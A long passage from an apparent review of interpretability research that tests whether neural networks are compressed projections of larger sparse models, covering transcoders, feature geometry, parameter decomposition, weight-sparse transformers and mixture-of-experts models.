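Training especially favors cross-layer transcoders that leave out steps. Suppose that Dallas makes layer 3 write "Texas", and that "Texas" makes layer 7 write "southern state". A faithful transcoder would use a second latent for the Texas step. But a single Dallas latent in an early layer could write both outputs directly, which would usually lower the sparsity penalty because fewer latents are active. This transcoder would match the original model until someone suppressed "Texas" after layer 3. The original would then stop writing "southern state", but the transcoder would still write it.

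*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model with a known circuit. The transcoders turned multi-step computations into sums of one-step computations, which common sparsity penalties encouraged. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where ordinary and cross-layer transcoders sometimes implied very different circuits for the same behaviour.

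This fault would hide intermediate steps, so it is unlikely to have produced the Texas step in the Dallas example. The shortcuts in that graph are more doubtful, because a transcoder that skipped a step would create similar shortcuts.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested faithfulness more broadly by making the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then comparing its effects on later layers. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so about 36 per cent of the squared length of one effect was at right angles to the other. Over further layers, the discrepancy in direction grew gradually and the discrepancy in size grew much faster. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on this test, although they reconstructed the activations better. If larger transcoders were converging on the true larger model, we would expect their responses to such changes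 to match the original's more closely too.

The graphs did better at predicting which latents influence each other. Across 20 prompts, the predicted influence of one latent on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first latent (1 would mean identical rankings). The researchers made each change over only a few layers and think predictions are much less reliable many layers later.

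### How far this is from a runnable larger model

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from these successes. Even in those examples, the circuits they describe are a small fraction of what the model does. On unusual inputs, the method can fail almost completely. When a request for malware was written with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace why the model refused. According to Neuronpedia, researchers at several other organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have helped replicate and extend the method.

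The successful interventions support a modest version of the computation claim. Some latents act as intermediate steps in Haiku's computation, and changing them changes the answer in the expected way. But the interventions don't show that the same neurons carry out many such computations at once, which would distinguish a compressed larger model from an ordinary network with intermediate steps.

Work in 2026 has made partial progress. The expanded one-layer model of Turner and colleagues computes its own attention patterns from virtual weights, so it can run on any text without taking them from the original model. It still needs an error term for its transcoder, and it keeps the original division of attention into four parts, which probably mix several functions. They also describe cross-layer transcoders trained to connect each latent to only a few earlier ones, which is meant to reduce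 interference. Methods that decompose the weights directly can cover attention too, but the largest model Shi and colleagues report for them has about 67 million parameters.

For a model of Haiku's size, a runnable larger model would have to work without error terms, compute its own attention, and use the same connections for every prompt. The local replacement model does none of these. The full replacement model has no error terms and runs on any text, but it keeps the original model's attention layers. For the 18-layer model, it also predicted a different next token from the original on half of the harder prompts.

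## Can every concept be a single neuron of the larger model?

Dictionaries and transcoders describe a model in units that each have one direction and one strength. According to the unit claim, these are also the model's own units, so each concept could be a single neuron of the larger model. The best-known challenge to this claim is that some concepts seem to need several dimensions.

### The days of the week on a circle

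A concept that takes up several dimensions is compatible with the unit claim if it is several simpler features added together. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for features that can't be split up. They call a feature reducible if rotating its space separates it into parts that vary independently or into parts that are never active together. For example, location might split into latitude and longitude, which vary independently, and breed of dog might split into one feature per breed, no two of which are active together.

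Engels and colleagues searched sparse autoencoder dictionaries for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, a larger open model. Each latent in an autoencoder has a fixed direction, so the autoencoder tends to cover a circle with many latents that point in similar directions. They grouped latents by similarity and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, one group placed the days of the week around a circle in calendar order. Other groups did the same for the months and for the years of the 20th century.

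To test whether models use these circles, they gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They took the activation at the word "Monday", moved it to another day's position on the circle, and replaced everything outside the plane of the circle with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation did. When they tried other points in the plane, the answer depended on the point's angle.

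The circle therefore carries the information about which day it is. The intervention doesn't show that the model adds days by rotating around the circle, where adding two days would be a turn of 103 degrees. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B adds months differently. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. When the internal result of a month question was copied into an ordinary addition prompt, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60 per cent of cases. The model does the addition with circles that have periods of 2, 5 and 10, not with the circle of months, and the same 28 neurons in one layer help to add numbers, months, weekdays and hours.

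There is also some doubt whether the weekday circle is a circle. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves Mistral's activation slightly towards Sunday, as if the positions between days stood for times. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found such shifts in Llama 3.1 8B too. But the shifts for clock times were at most 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by about a minute at most, while an equally large move in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

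The spaces between days didn't stand for uncertainty either, since prompts like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" mostly moved activations towards the centre of the circle along the line for one of the days. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle.

This finding supports the unit claim, because seven neurons, one for each day, could describe these activations, firing less strongly when the model is less certain. However, weekdays are already discrete, so a continuous quantity is a better test.

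### Counting characters along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study first published in October 2025, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to compute how many characters the current line contains.

The researchers averaged Haiku's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of their variance. Within those six dimensions, replacing the average for the true count with the average for another changed whether Haiku predicted a line break. Deleting the six dimensions worsened Haiku's predictions much more when the next token was a line break than when it wasn't.

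Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why one direction isn't enough to represent the count, even though a linear readout can predict it very accurately (R² = 0.985). The first is that placing 150 counts on a single line, far enough apart to tell from one another, would need a huge range of activation strengths, whereas a curve can separate neighbouring counts well while keeping all the vectors similar in length.

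The second reason is that the model has to compare the count with the line width. Attention layers compare two vectors by transforming them and taking their dot product. If each quantity were one number, the dot product would be proportional to count times width. For a count of 45, it would be proportional to 2250 at a width of 50 and 4050 at a width of 90, so it would be higher for the line with more room left. If each quantity lies on a curve instead, the model can rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The dot product then peaks just before the end of the line, whatever the width. Gurnee and colleagues found several attention heads (separate parts of an attention layer) that do this with different offsets.

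This curve is hard to reconcile with the unit claim. A dictionary describes it with ten latents, each active over a range of character counts, such as about 35 to 55 for one and about 45 to 65 for another. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. A latent's strength therefore doesn't measure how much of a concept is present, and "35 to 55 characters" is a section of a scale that the dictionary has divided. The divisions aren't arbitrary, because the same family of latents appears in dictionaries of different sizes, although some latents split further by line width.

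Compression could also explain the curve's shape. Suppose that every count had a direction similar to those of its neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. 150 dimensions are easily enough for this. If we project these directions into five dimensions, counts somewhat further apart get opposing directions, and counts further apart still get similar ones again. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in Haiku and suggest it can be seen as interference. So the curve does look like a projection of a larger structure, but that structure is a continuous scale.

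### Small groups of neurons

Defenders of the projection hypothesis can let a concept have several neurons. Olah takes a representation to be linear if features combine by addition and get stronger as their vectors get longer, which allows a feature to have several dimensions. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense. They propose replacing the sum of single directions, x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …, with

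h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

where each fᵢ is a short list of numbers and the columns of the matrix Vᵢ span that feature's own small subspace. Different features' subspaces are nearly perpendicular, and few features are active at once. In the larger model, each feature would then have a small group of neurons.

The table shows three ways to give the larger model the concepts from the two studies.

| Neurons in the larger model | Days of the week | Character count | Meaning of one neuron's strength |
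|---|---|---|---|
| One for each value | 7 | 150 | How strongly the model represents that value |
| Overlapping ranges | Not needed | 10 | How close the count is to the neuron's preferred value |
| One for each coordinate | 2 | 6 | Unclear without the rest of the group |

If a concept can be a group of neurons, a layer can still hold more features than it has dimensions. The features still add together, and sparsity still limits the interference between groups. The width results from earlier sections would need to account for the number of dimensions in each feature.

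The revision gives up the idea that each neuron has a meaning. The coordinates of a circle are a cosine and a sine, and we could turn both axes by 20 degrees without changing anything the group represents. This makes the uniqueness claim weaker, because the subspace may be definite even though the neurons in it aren't. Connections also become harder to read. Turning a weekday forward by two days takes the four weights

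−0.22, −0.97

0.97, −0.22

and no single one of them means "two days later". Someone reading the larger model would have to interpret each block of weights as a whole.

How much this matters depends on how common such features are. Engels and colleagues ranked 1000 groups of GPT-2 latents by their measure of irreducibility. The circles for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, but the researchers found few other interpretable groups. They don't know whether this is because most multidimensional features have more than two dimensions, because their method missed them, or because there are hardly any.

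### A code that uses size

Groups of neurons don't help if a network uses the size of a vector to keep different items apart. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to memorise a sequence and repeat it. These networks read a sequence one token at a time and keep a running summary. The smallest ones, with 48 or 64 values in their summary, always learned to store the token at each position by magnitude. The researchers compare the result to an onion because the tokens form layers of different sizes.

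A simplified version has two letters and one number. Let A be +1 and B be −1, and store the first letter at full size and the second at a tenth of that:

h = first + 0.1 × second

| Sequence | Stored number |
|---|---|
| BB | −1.1 |
| BA | −0.9 |
| AB | 0.9 |
| AA | 1.1 |

The sign of the stored number gives the first letter. After the network subtracts it, the sign of the remainder gives the second. But the second letter alternates down the table, so no threshold on the stored number can identify it. If the four sequences are equally common, a linear readout recovers only about 1 per cent of the second letter's variance, even though the number determines both letters exactly.

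In this example h is still a weighted sum, so it could be a projection of a larger model with one neuron for each position. But both neurons have the same direction, so a dictionary of directions would not distinguish them. The onion networks therefore suggest that a layer could contain concepts that neither a linear probe nor a sparse autoencoder can find.

It is unclear how relevant this is to language models. Networks with 128 or more values stored each position in its own linear subspace, although Csordás and colleagues found that they were compatible with onion-based mechanisms too. The task also suits the onion code, because the network outputs the tokens one at a time and can remove each one before it reads the next. In a language model, many later computations may need different features at once. But the onion code appeared when space was tightest, and the projection hypothesis assumes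 language models are short of space too.

### When the arrangement of directions matters

Jake Mendel, in Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024), argues that we wouldn't understand a layer even if an autoencoder found all its features with no reconstruction error and we had a perfect description of when each one is active. He tests an explanation by imagining that somebody uses it to build a replacement for the layer. According to the superposition hypothesis, feature directions overlap only because the layer has more features than dimensions, so almost any set of nearly perpendicular directions should work. But if the builder gave Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday random directions, the replacement would lose the circular order in which the original layer arranges the days, and the rest of the model might need that order.

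We could avoid this by providing the original directions too. Mendel considers that cheating, because a huge table of numbers explains no more than the model's own weights would. He also doubts that circles are rare exceptions. They are easy to see in two dimensions, and researchers already knew them from small networks trained on arithmetic, so other structures may have gone unnoticed. The clusters of related latents and the way latents split in larger dictionaries also suggest that position carries meaning.

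An autoencoder could find "blue" and "boat" clusters even if the model didn't compute with them. Sentences about blue boats might lie near sentences about blue things and sentences about boats simply because their meanings are similar. Mendel thinks a better theory might add an account of geometry to superposition, or replace superposition and explain the success of autoencoders as a side effect. A third possibility is that each shape will need its own explanation. In a review of the post, Adam Scherlis agreed that related features are grouped together and that the superposition hypothesis doesn't predict this.

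The best reply is that the larger-model hypothesis does predict some of these shapes if we drop the assumption that features are independent. In the word network of Prieto and colleagues, for example, correlations and a lack of space arranged the months in a circle. One test is to widen the network, since a shape that exists only to save space should then disappear. The months did become nearly perpendicular as the network got wider, but Roman numerals still had an ordered arrangement at the same width.

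But correlations can't explain every shape. Prieto and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the direction from one American city to another. Each pair appeared only once in the data, so no two cities were correlated. The network still arranged the cities like a map, and a linear readout could predict the locations of cities it hadn't been fitted on (R² = 0.98). Keeping only the map's dimensions gave 93 per cent accuracy, compared with 98 per cent for the whole network. Removing them reduced accuracy to 22 per cent.

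The network needs this map's geometry, but the map still fits the unit claim quite well, because the larger model could have one neuron for latitude and one for longitude. Someone who expected a neuron for each city, such as Seattle, would see a puzzling arrangement of a thousand directions, when the network has two features that vary in strength. Some of the geometry Mendel describes could therefore come from choosing the wrong features.

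Haiku's line counting is harder to explain away. Its attention heads can compare every count with every width using a single rotation, because the curves for counts and widths have matching shapes. If the directions were random, the heads would have to learn each match separately. So a real language model uses the arrangement of these directions, and a list of ten latents with descriptions would leave that out. The objection seems right that superposition is an incomplete explanation, but superposition could still be a correct account of how features share space.

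### Must everything be a feature?

Even a full account of feature geometry would depend on there being features to arrange. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024), an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, separates two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. The weak version is that networks represent some concepts as directions. The strong version is that all of a network's computation can usefully be broken down into such directions, each with a specific function. Smith considers the weak version well supported and the strong one "much more speculative". Finding many more latents like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge wouldn't establish the strong version, because it would show only that more concepts have directions.

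The essay also contrasts explicit representations with tacit ones. For example, a pocket calculator gives the same answer for 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, but it doesn't store the rule that order makes no difference. A language model could likewise have a habit or skill that is spread over its weights, with no feature representing it. We could describe the skill in words, but we wouldn't find a neuron for it in the larger model.

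Smith also points out in the comments on the essay that two parts of the unit claim are independent. A network could represent only interpretable concepts but in a more complicated format than directions, or it could use directions that nobody can interpret. The onion networks are an example of the first case. In the second, the storage claim would still hold, but the larger model would be as hard to interpret as the observed one.

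One reply is to define "feature" more loosely, so that circles, curves and skills all count. Smith calls this a common move, and it makes the hypothesis harder to test. He counts a structure that clearly does something in the algorithm but can't be written as separate directions as evidence against the strong version, and cites the weekday circles. Later results on weekdays weaken that example, and the character curve is a better one.

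Researchers can also sensibly leave the strong version undecided and measure how much of a model its features explain. The measurements so far don't support the strong version. The GPT-4 reconstructions discussed earlier performed like a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The missing part could be rare features or computation without features, and we can't tell which from the loss in performance.

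Smith has since become more confident. He later wrote that his general argument was correct and had anticipated a move away from the strong hypothesis, and that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title. This is his judgement of his own argument, and defenders of the strong hypothesis could still say that better dictionaries will close the gap, but the burden of proof is on them. The storage claim requires only the weak hypothesis, while Olah's upstairs model requires something close to the strong one, because all of its computation takes place between neurons with clear meanings.

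### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

If concepts may not be the right units, researchers can look for separate pieces of computation in the weights. This is called parameter decomposition. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* by Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the first version discussed here, attribution-based parameter decomposition. It treats all the weights of a network as one long vector θ and splits it into components of the same length:

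θ = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …

The components of the split must add up to the original weights. On any one input, a few of them should be enough to reproduce the network's output. Each component should also be simple, for example by reading from and writing to few directions. The method estimates how much each component contributes to the output and keeps only the highest-scoring ones active (*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, 2025).

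The projection of French, baseball and code into two dimensions illustrates a good split. Its matrix has one column for each concept. We can write it as the sum of three matrices, each of which keeps one column and sets the other two to zero. On a text that is only in French, the matrix that keeps the French column gives the same result as all three together. We can therefore identify three mechanisms in a two-dimensional layer without assuming that the activations are made of concepts.

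Showing that P₁ and P₂ add up to the original weights proves little by itself, because we could choose P₁ at random and let P₂ be whatever is left. The evidence has to come from the other two requirements and from cases where the right answer is known. Braun and colleagues report three such cases, in which their method recovered the individual features of a toy model of superposition, separated the computations for individual features in their "compressed computation" network, and identified mechanisms spread over more than one layer. The second case is now less convincing because Bhagat and colleagues traced that network's advantage to mixing.

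The method also took a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the method's large components with smaller ones that each read one direction and write one direction. A learned function estimates how much each small component matters on a given input. Training randomly weakens the components that the function estimates don't matter, and aims to keep the network's output the same. Bushnaq and colleagues report that this recovers the known mechanisms of toy models more accurately and works on slightly larger networks. A mechanism that needs several dimensions, such as rotating a circle, is split into several small components, which researchers then have to group together.

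*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes adversarial parameter decomposition, the latest successor covered here, which still requires the components to sum to the network's weights. Scale is still the main weakness of this approach. The 67-million-parameter model mentioned earlier is far smaller than GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, on which researchers have trained sparse autoencoders.

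Parameter decomposition also produces a larger object, a set of partial copies of the observed network whose weights add up exactly to the original weights. Most of these copies are inactive on any one input. This differs from Olah's upstairs model, which is a wider network.

| | Larger model made of neurons | Decomposition of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A concept | A piece of computation |
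| Active on one input | Few neurons | Few components |
| Relation to the observed network | Projection, with interference | Sum, with no remainder |
| A curved feature | Needs several neurons | Can belong to one mechanism |
| A skill without its own concept | Has no neuron | Can have a component |

This kind of object fits the limit Bushnaq and Mendel derived, that a network can't perform more separate operations than it has parameters. It would also support a version of the computation claim without the unit claim, because a network could use shared neurons to carry out many sparse mechanisms even if the mechanisms' inputs and outputs weren't single concepts. But researchers would have to interpret the components too. Knowing that a component matters on certain texts doesn't tell them what it computes, and they may still have to understand the activations it takes as input to find out.

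## What happens when a wider, sparser model is actually built?

The methods described so far are attempts to reconstruct a larger network from a trained one. Researchers can also train a wide, sparse network directly and check whether each neuron represents a single concept. The projection hypothesis predicts that it will if the network has enough neurons and nothing in training favors using one neuron for several concepts.

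Superposition is easy to remove in toy models. Elhage and colleagues report that penalizing the hidden layer's total activation removes it but raises the loss. They expected language models to perform much worse without superposition too, because a network that shares neurons among features probably performs as well as a much larger one that doesn't. But they thought even a weak network without superposition would be useful, since researchers could read its features off its neurons and look for the same features in ordinary networks.

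### Transformers with most weights set to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code. In the sparsest ones, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. After every training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started by keeping all the weights and gradually kept fewer. Because they chose how many weights to keep, they could widen a network without adding nonzero weights. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero.

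Sparse weights discourage a network from mixing concepts, because a concept spread over ten neurons needs connections to and from all ten, and each neuron has only a few.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do it when everything else was fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (models without the restriction on weights) that predicted code equally well. Disabling only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task.

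Part of the 16-fold difference may come from how the researchers measured size. Their main measure counts connections (nonzero weights), but the search removes whole neurons and channels rather than single connections. If a task needed ten inputs and ten neurons, a dense circuit would have 100 connections between them even if most did almost nothing, while a sparse one might have ten.

The circuits' behavior is better evidence. In the circuit for quotation marks, an early layer writes two values at the opening mark. The first is positive for both kinds of mark, and the second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model predicts. The four components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine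 of them. It is still debatable whether each concept has its own unit, because the second value could be one feature with two signs, or two features stored in opposite directions, like the antipodal pairs in the toy models.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text and uses the result as a measure of nesting depth. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with a single bracket. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they use a similar algorithm. But a dense model could average over the text in this way whether or not it stores its features in superposition.

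Many units had less clear meanings. Only some of the units in the quotation-mark circuit had a single meaning across the whole training distribution. In harder tasks, concepts were often spread over several units that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. A little sharing may be useful at any width, which would count against the prediction. Or the networks may still be too narrow, since they have thousands of units per layer, while typical sparse autoencoders have millions.

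The sparse models need 100 to 1000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability. Some of the extra compute is due to inefficient training, which leaves many neurons permanently inactive, so this figure doesn't measure how much compute superposition saves. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made the circuits simpler and the predictions worse. Widening the network improved this trade-off, but the researchers have not managed to keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones.

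*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single connections in one of OpenAI's sparse coding models, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and a small Pythia model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be interpreted on their own, a far larger fraction than in the dense ones. The hypothesized larger model should have readable connections of this kind. But the researchers imposed the sparsity, so we can't tell from this result whether an ordinary dense network is a projection of a larger sparse one.

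### Bridges to an existing dense model

Gao and colleagues also tried to link sparse and dense models. They trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one, with a *bridge* before each attention layer and each MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which converts them back. The decoder is a linear map, so it is a projection h ≈ Wx of the kind the hypothesis describes, except that x holds the activations of an actual network.

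Training optimized the sparse model to predict code and the bridges to translate accurately. It also optimized mixed runs, which start in one model and cross a bridge to the other partway through, to match the dense model's output. The sparse model has its own attention layers, unlike the replacement models built from transcoders.

The researchers then changed one value in the sparse model, passed the change through the decoder and added it to the dense model's activations. In the first test, they changed the value for the type of quotation mark from double to single. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. In the second, they changed a value that marks lines starting with words such as "while". These lines have to end in a colon. On the line "return True", the change made the dense model more likely to add a colon, but the effect was weaker.

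This is the most direct link so far between a dense network and a sparse one that can run by itself, but it is very preliminary. The researchers picked both values by hand, and the dense model had only four layers. They also trained the sparse model to fit the dense one, so the match doesn't show that the dense model was a projection of a sparse network before they built the bridges.

### Splitting neurons without adding weights

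If a network performs badly because its concepts share neurons, spreading the same weights over more neurons should help. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested this on small networks in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*. They trained an ordinary network, then replaced each neuron with two or four sub-neurons, dividing the neuron's input weights among them so that no two shared an input. They pruned the smallest weights to keep the number of nonzero weights constant, and trained both the original and the expanded network further.

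In the main task, the inputs form groups of four on/off values, called *clauses*, and the network has to detect whether every value in at least one clause is on. Each clause counts as one feature. With eight clauses and eight neurons, the ordinary network was right 78.7 per cent of the time. Splitting each neuron in two at random raised this to 88.7 per cent, while a split that kept each clause's inputs together raised it to 99.4 per cent.

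Random splits can help by reducing collisions between clauses. Two clauses collide in a sub-neuron if it reads all eight of their inputs. Each input lands in a given half with probability ½, so all eight land there with probability 1/256. There are twice as many sub-neurons as neurons, so the expected number of collisions falls by a factor of 128. But a random split also separates inputs of the same clause. With eight neurons, about 40 per cent of the clauses would have no sub-neuron that reads all four of their inputs, which may be why the random split did worse.

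Kong and colleagues measured polysemanticity in two ways. The first was the fraction of a dimension that each feature receives, as in the toy models, and splitting increased the total over all features. The second was the cosine similarity between the neurons' weight vectors, which fell in all but one setting. The split itself causes some of both changes. The fractions can't add up to more than the number of neurons, so doubling the neurons raises the limit. Dividing inputs at random between two sub-neurons roughly halves the average similarity before any further training. Accuracy is more informative, and it rose most where these measures changed most.

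The original network had enough neurons for its eight clauses, so the gain doesn't show that it was short of them. One neuron can detect a clause by adding up its four inputs and subtracting three, so eight neurons were enough. The network still shared neurons between clauses when it didn't need to, like the small networks of Lecomte and colleagues. In other settings with more clauses than neurons, the gains usually grew as neurons became scarcer, up to about 16 clauses for eight neurons.

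Splitting also improved image classifiers on four datasets, and the smallest networks improved most. On one dataset, a 32-neuron network randomly split into four times as many neurons performed as well as an ordinary network with 1.2 times as many weights. The extra neurons alone don't explain the improvement, because networks with the same number of sub-neurons and weights but overlapping inputs generally did worse. Grouping related inputs had helped a lot with clauses, but on images it did no better than splitting at random. Either the grouping method missed the real features or most of the benefit doesn't depend on giving each concept its own neuron. Kong and colleagues didn't test transformers.

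*DUNE* (2026) splits a polysemantic neuron into one subunit for each concept it responds to and divides the neuron's incoming weights among them, aiming to leave the network's behaviour unchanged. Dividing the weights alone can change the output. If two subunits receive inputs of 3 and −1, their ReLU outputs add up to 3, while the original neuron would output ReLU(3 − 1) = 2. Splitting neurons one at a time also doesn't recover the larger model, because a concept spread over five neurons would end up with five subunits instead of one neuron.

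### Models that run only some of their neurons

A mixture-of-experts model divides a layer's neurons into blocks, called *experts*, and a router chooses a few experts for each token. Elhage and colleagues predicted in 2022 that such models would have less superposition. An ordinary network computes every neuron for every token, so a neuron needed for one token in a thousand takes as much compute as one needed for every token. Sharing neurons between rare concepts avoids most of that waste. A network that could skip inactive neurons would waste less compute, so it would gain less from sharing them.

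Suppose that French and baseball are each present in 1 per cent of tokens, and never together.

| Arrangement | Neurons computed per token, ordinary network | Neurons computed per token, if inactive ones cost nothing |
|---|---|---|
| One shared neuron | 1 | 0.02 |
| Two separate neurons | 2 | 0.02 |

In the last column, separate neurons take no more compute than a shared one and cause no interference. Real mixture-of-experts models are somewhere in between, because they can skip only whole experts, not individual neurons.

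*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested the prediction in the toy model of storage, with 100 features. It compared an ordinary network with 20 dimensions to networks that divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. With more experts, each dimension held fewer features, but the ordinary network reconstructed the features better at every level of sparsity. Elhage and colleagues had a slightly different comparison in mind, in which the mixture-of-experts model has more neurons for the same compute. In much smaller networks with equal compute per input, the experts again tended to have less superposition.

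The trend in the larger networks may also be partly an artefact of how features per dimension are calculated. The formula divides by the number of active experts, which rose from one to five in these networks. The paper describes another term in the formula in two ways, and under one of them, dividing by more experts automatically lowers the result.

Chaudhari and colleagues also show that routing can remove superposition completely if the number of active features never exceeds a fixed limit, but the network then needs an expert for every possible combination of active features. For five active features out of 100, that would be about 75 million experts.

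*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) was the first broad test on language models. It applied the sparse probes of Gurnee and colleagues to 12 models and 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code. Single neurons in mixture-of-experts models identified the concepts better than single neurons in ordinary models that use about as many parameters per token. The advantage was largest when the probe could use just one neuron. The advantage was also smaller for Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts on each token, than for a Qwen model that runs about 6 per cent. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token, also did better than OLMo-7B, which uses all 7 billion, so total size is unlikely to explain the difference.

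The results match the prediction, but the test favours mixture-of-experts models in two ways. The researchers probed each expert only on the tokens the router had sent to it. If ten experts each handled a tenth of all French text, a neuron in one of them could get a perfect score while missing 90 per cent of the French. They also reported the best expert in the whole model for each concept, and having so many more candidates makes a high score by luck more likely.

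A good score with one neuron also doesn't prove that the neuron is monosemantic, as Gurnee and colleagues showed with their word-pair neurons. Herbst and colleagues don't claim that the experts are free of superposition, and they think concepts could also overlap between experts.

*Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) reports the same advantage for features related to personalising answers, but it too probes only the tokens sent to each expert. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) finds that the neurons specialised for one subject area overlap with those for others. This overlap isn't necessarily polysemanticity, since a neuron for dates would be useful in both history and sport.

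### Why larger models are a poor test

If a feature is defined as something that gets its own neuron in a sufficiently large network, an easier experiment is to count single-concept neurons in ordinary models of increasing size. Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes to do this and got mixed results that depended on the type of feature.

Such counts are weak evidence, because larger models also learn more concepts. Suppose a layer with 1000 neurons represents 5000 concepts. A layer with 10,000 neurons could give each of those concepts its own neuron, but if it learned 50,000 concepts, there would still be five per neuron. There are many rare concepts to learn. Elhage and colleagues use themselves as an example, since language models know about some of them even though their names probably appear less than once in a million tokens. They left open whether superposition should disappear, stay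 constant or increase as models grow.

Ordinary training rewards a model for correct predictions, not for giving each concept its own neuron. If two concepts share a neuron but never occur together, separating them may not improve the predictions, so a wide model could keep polysemantic neurons even with plenty of room. The definition also doesn't say how large "sufficiently large" is, so anyone can attribute the absence of a single-concept neuron to the model being too small.

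### What a decisive comparison would need

A better experiment would use two networks trained separately on the same data, an ordinary narrow one and a wide one whose neurons have each been shown to represent a single concept. The wide network would have to predict the data at least as well as the narrow one, since otherwise it might lack some of the narrow one's concepts. Given the amount of compute Gao and colleagues report, this is feasible only for small models.

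The researchers would then fit a linear map W from the wide network's neurons to the narrow one's activations and test it on new text. New text is essential because a linear map from a million neurons can usually match the narrow network's activations exactly on up to a million tokens, whatever the neurons represent. The map should also do better than maps from a wide network with random weights and from an ordinary wide network with polysemantic neurons. Even then, a good fit would support only the storage claim.

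To test the computation claim, researchers would have to change one neuron in the wide network, make the corresponding change in the narrow one, and check that later layers and the final output respond in the same way. Gao and colleagues did a first version of this test with two edits made through their bridges, but a full test would need a large random sample of neurons and a sparse network not fitted to the dense one. Repeating the experiment with several wide networks would test the uniqueness claim, since they should all contain the same neurons if it is true.

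A failure to map a wide network onto the narrow one would be harder to interpret than a success. Two networks can learn different concepts from the same data, so the narrow one might still be a projection of some wide network that nobody had trained. But if several wide networks agreed closely with one another and none could be mapped onto the narrow one, it would be hard to argue that the narrow network was a compressed version of such a network.
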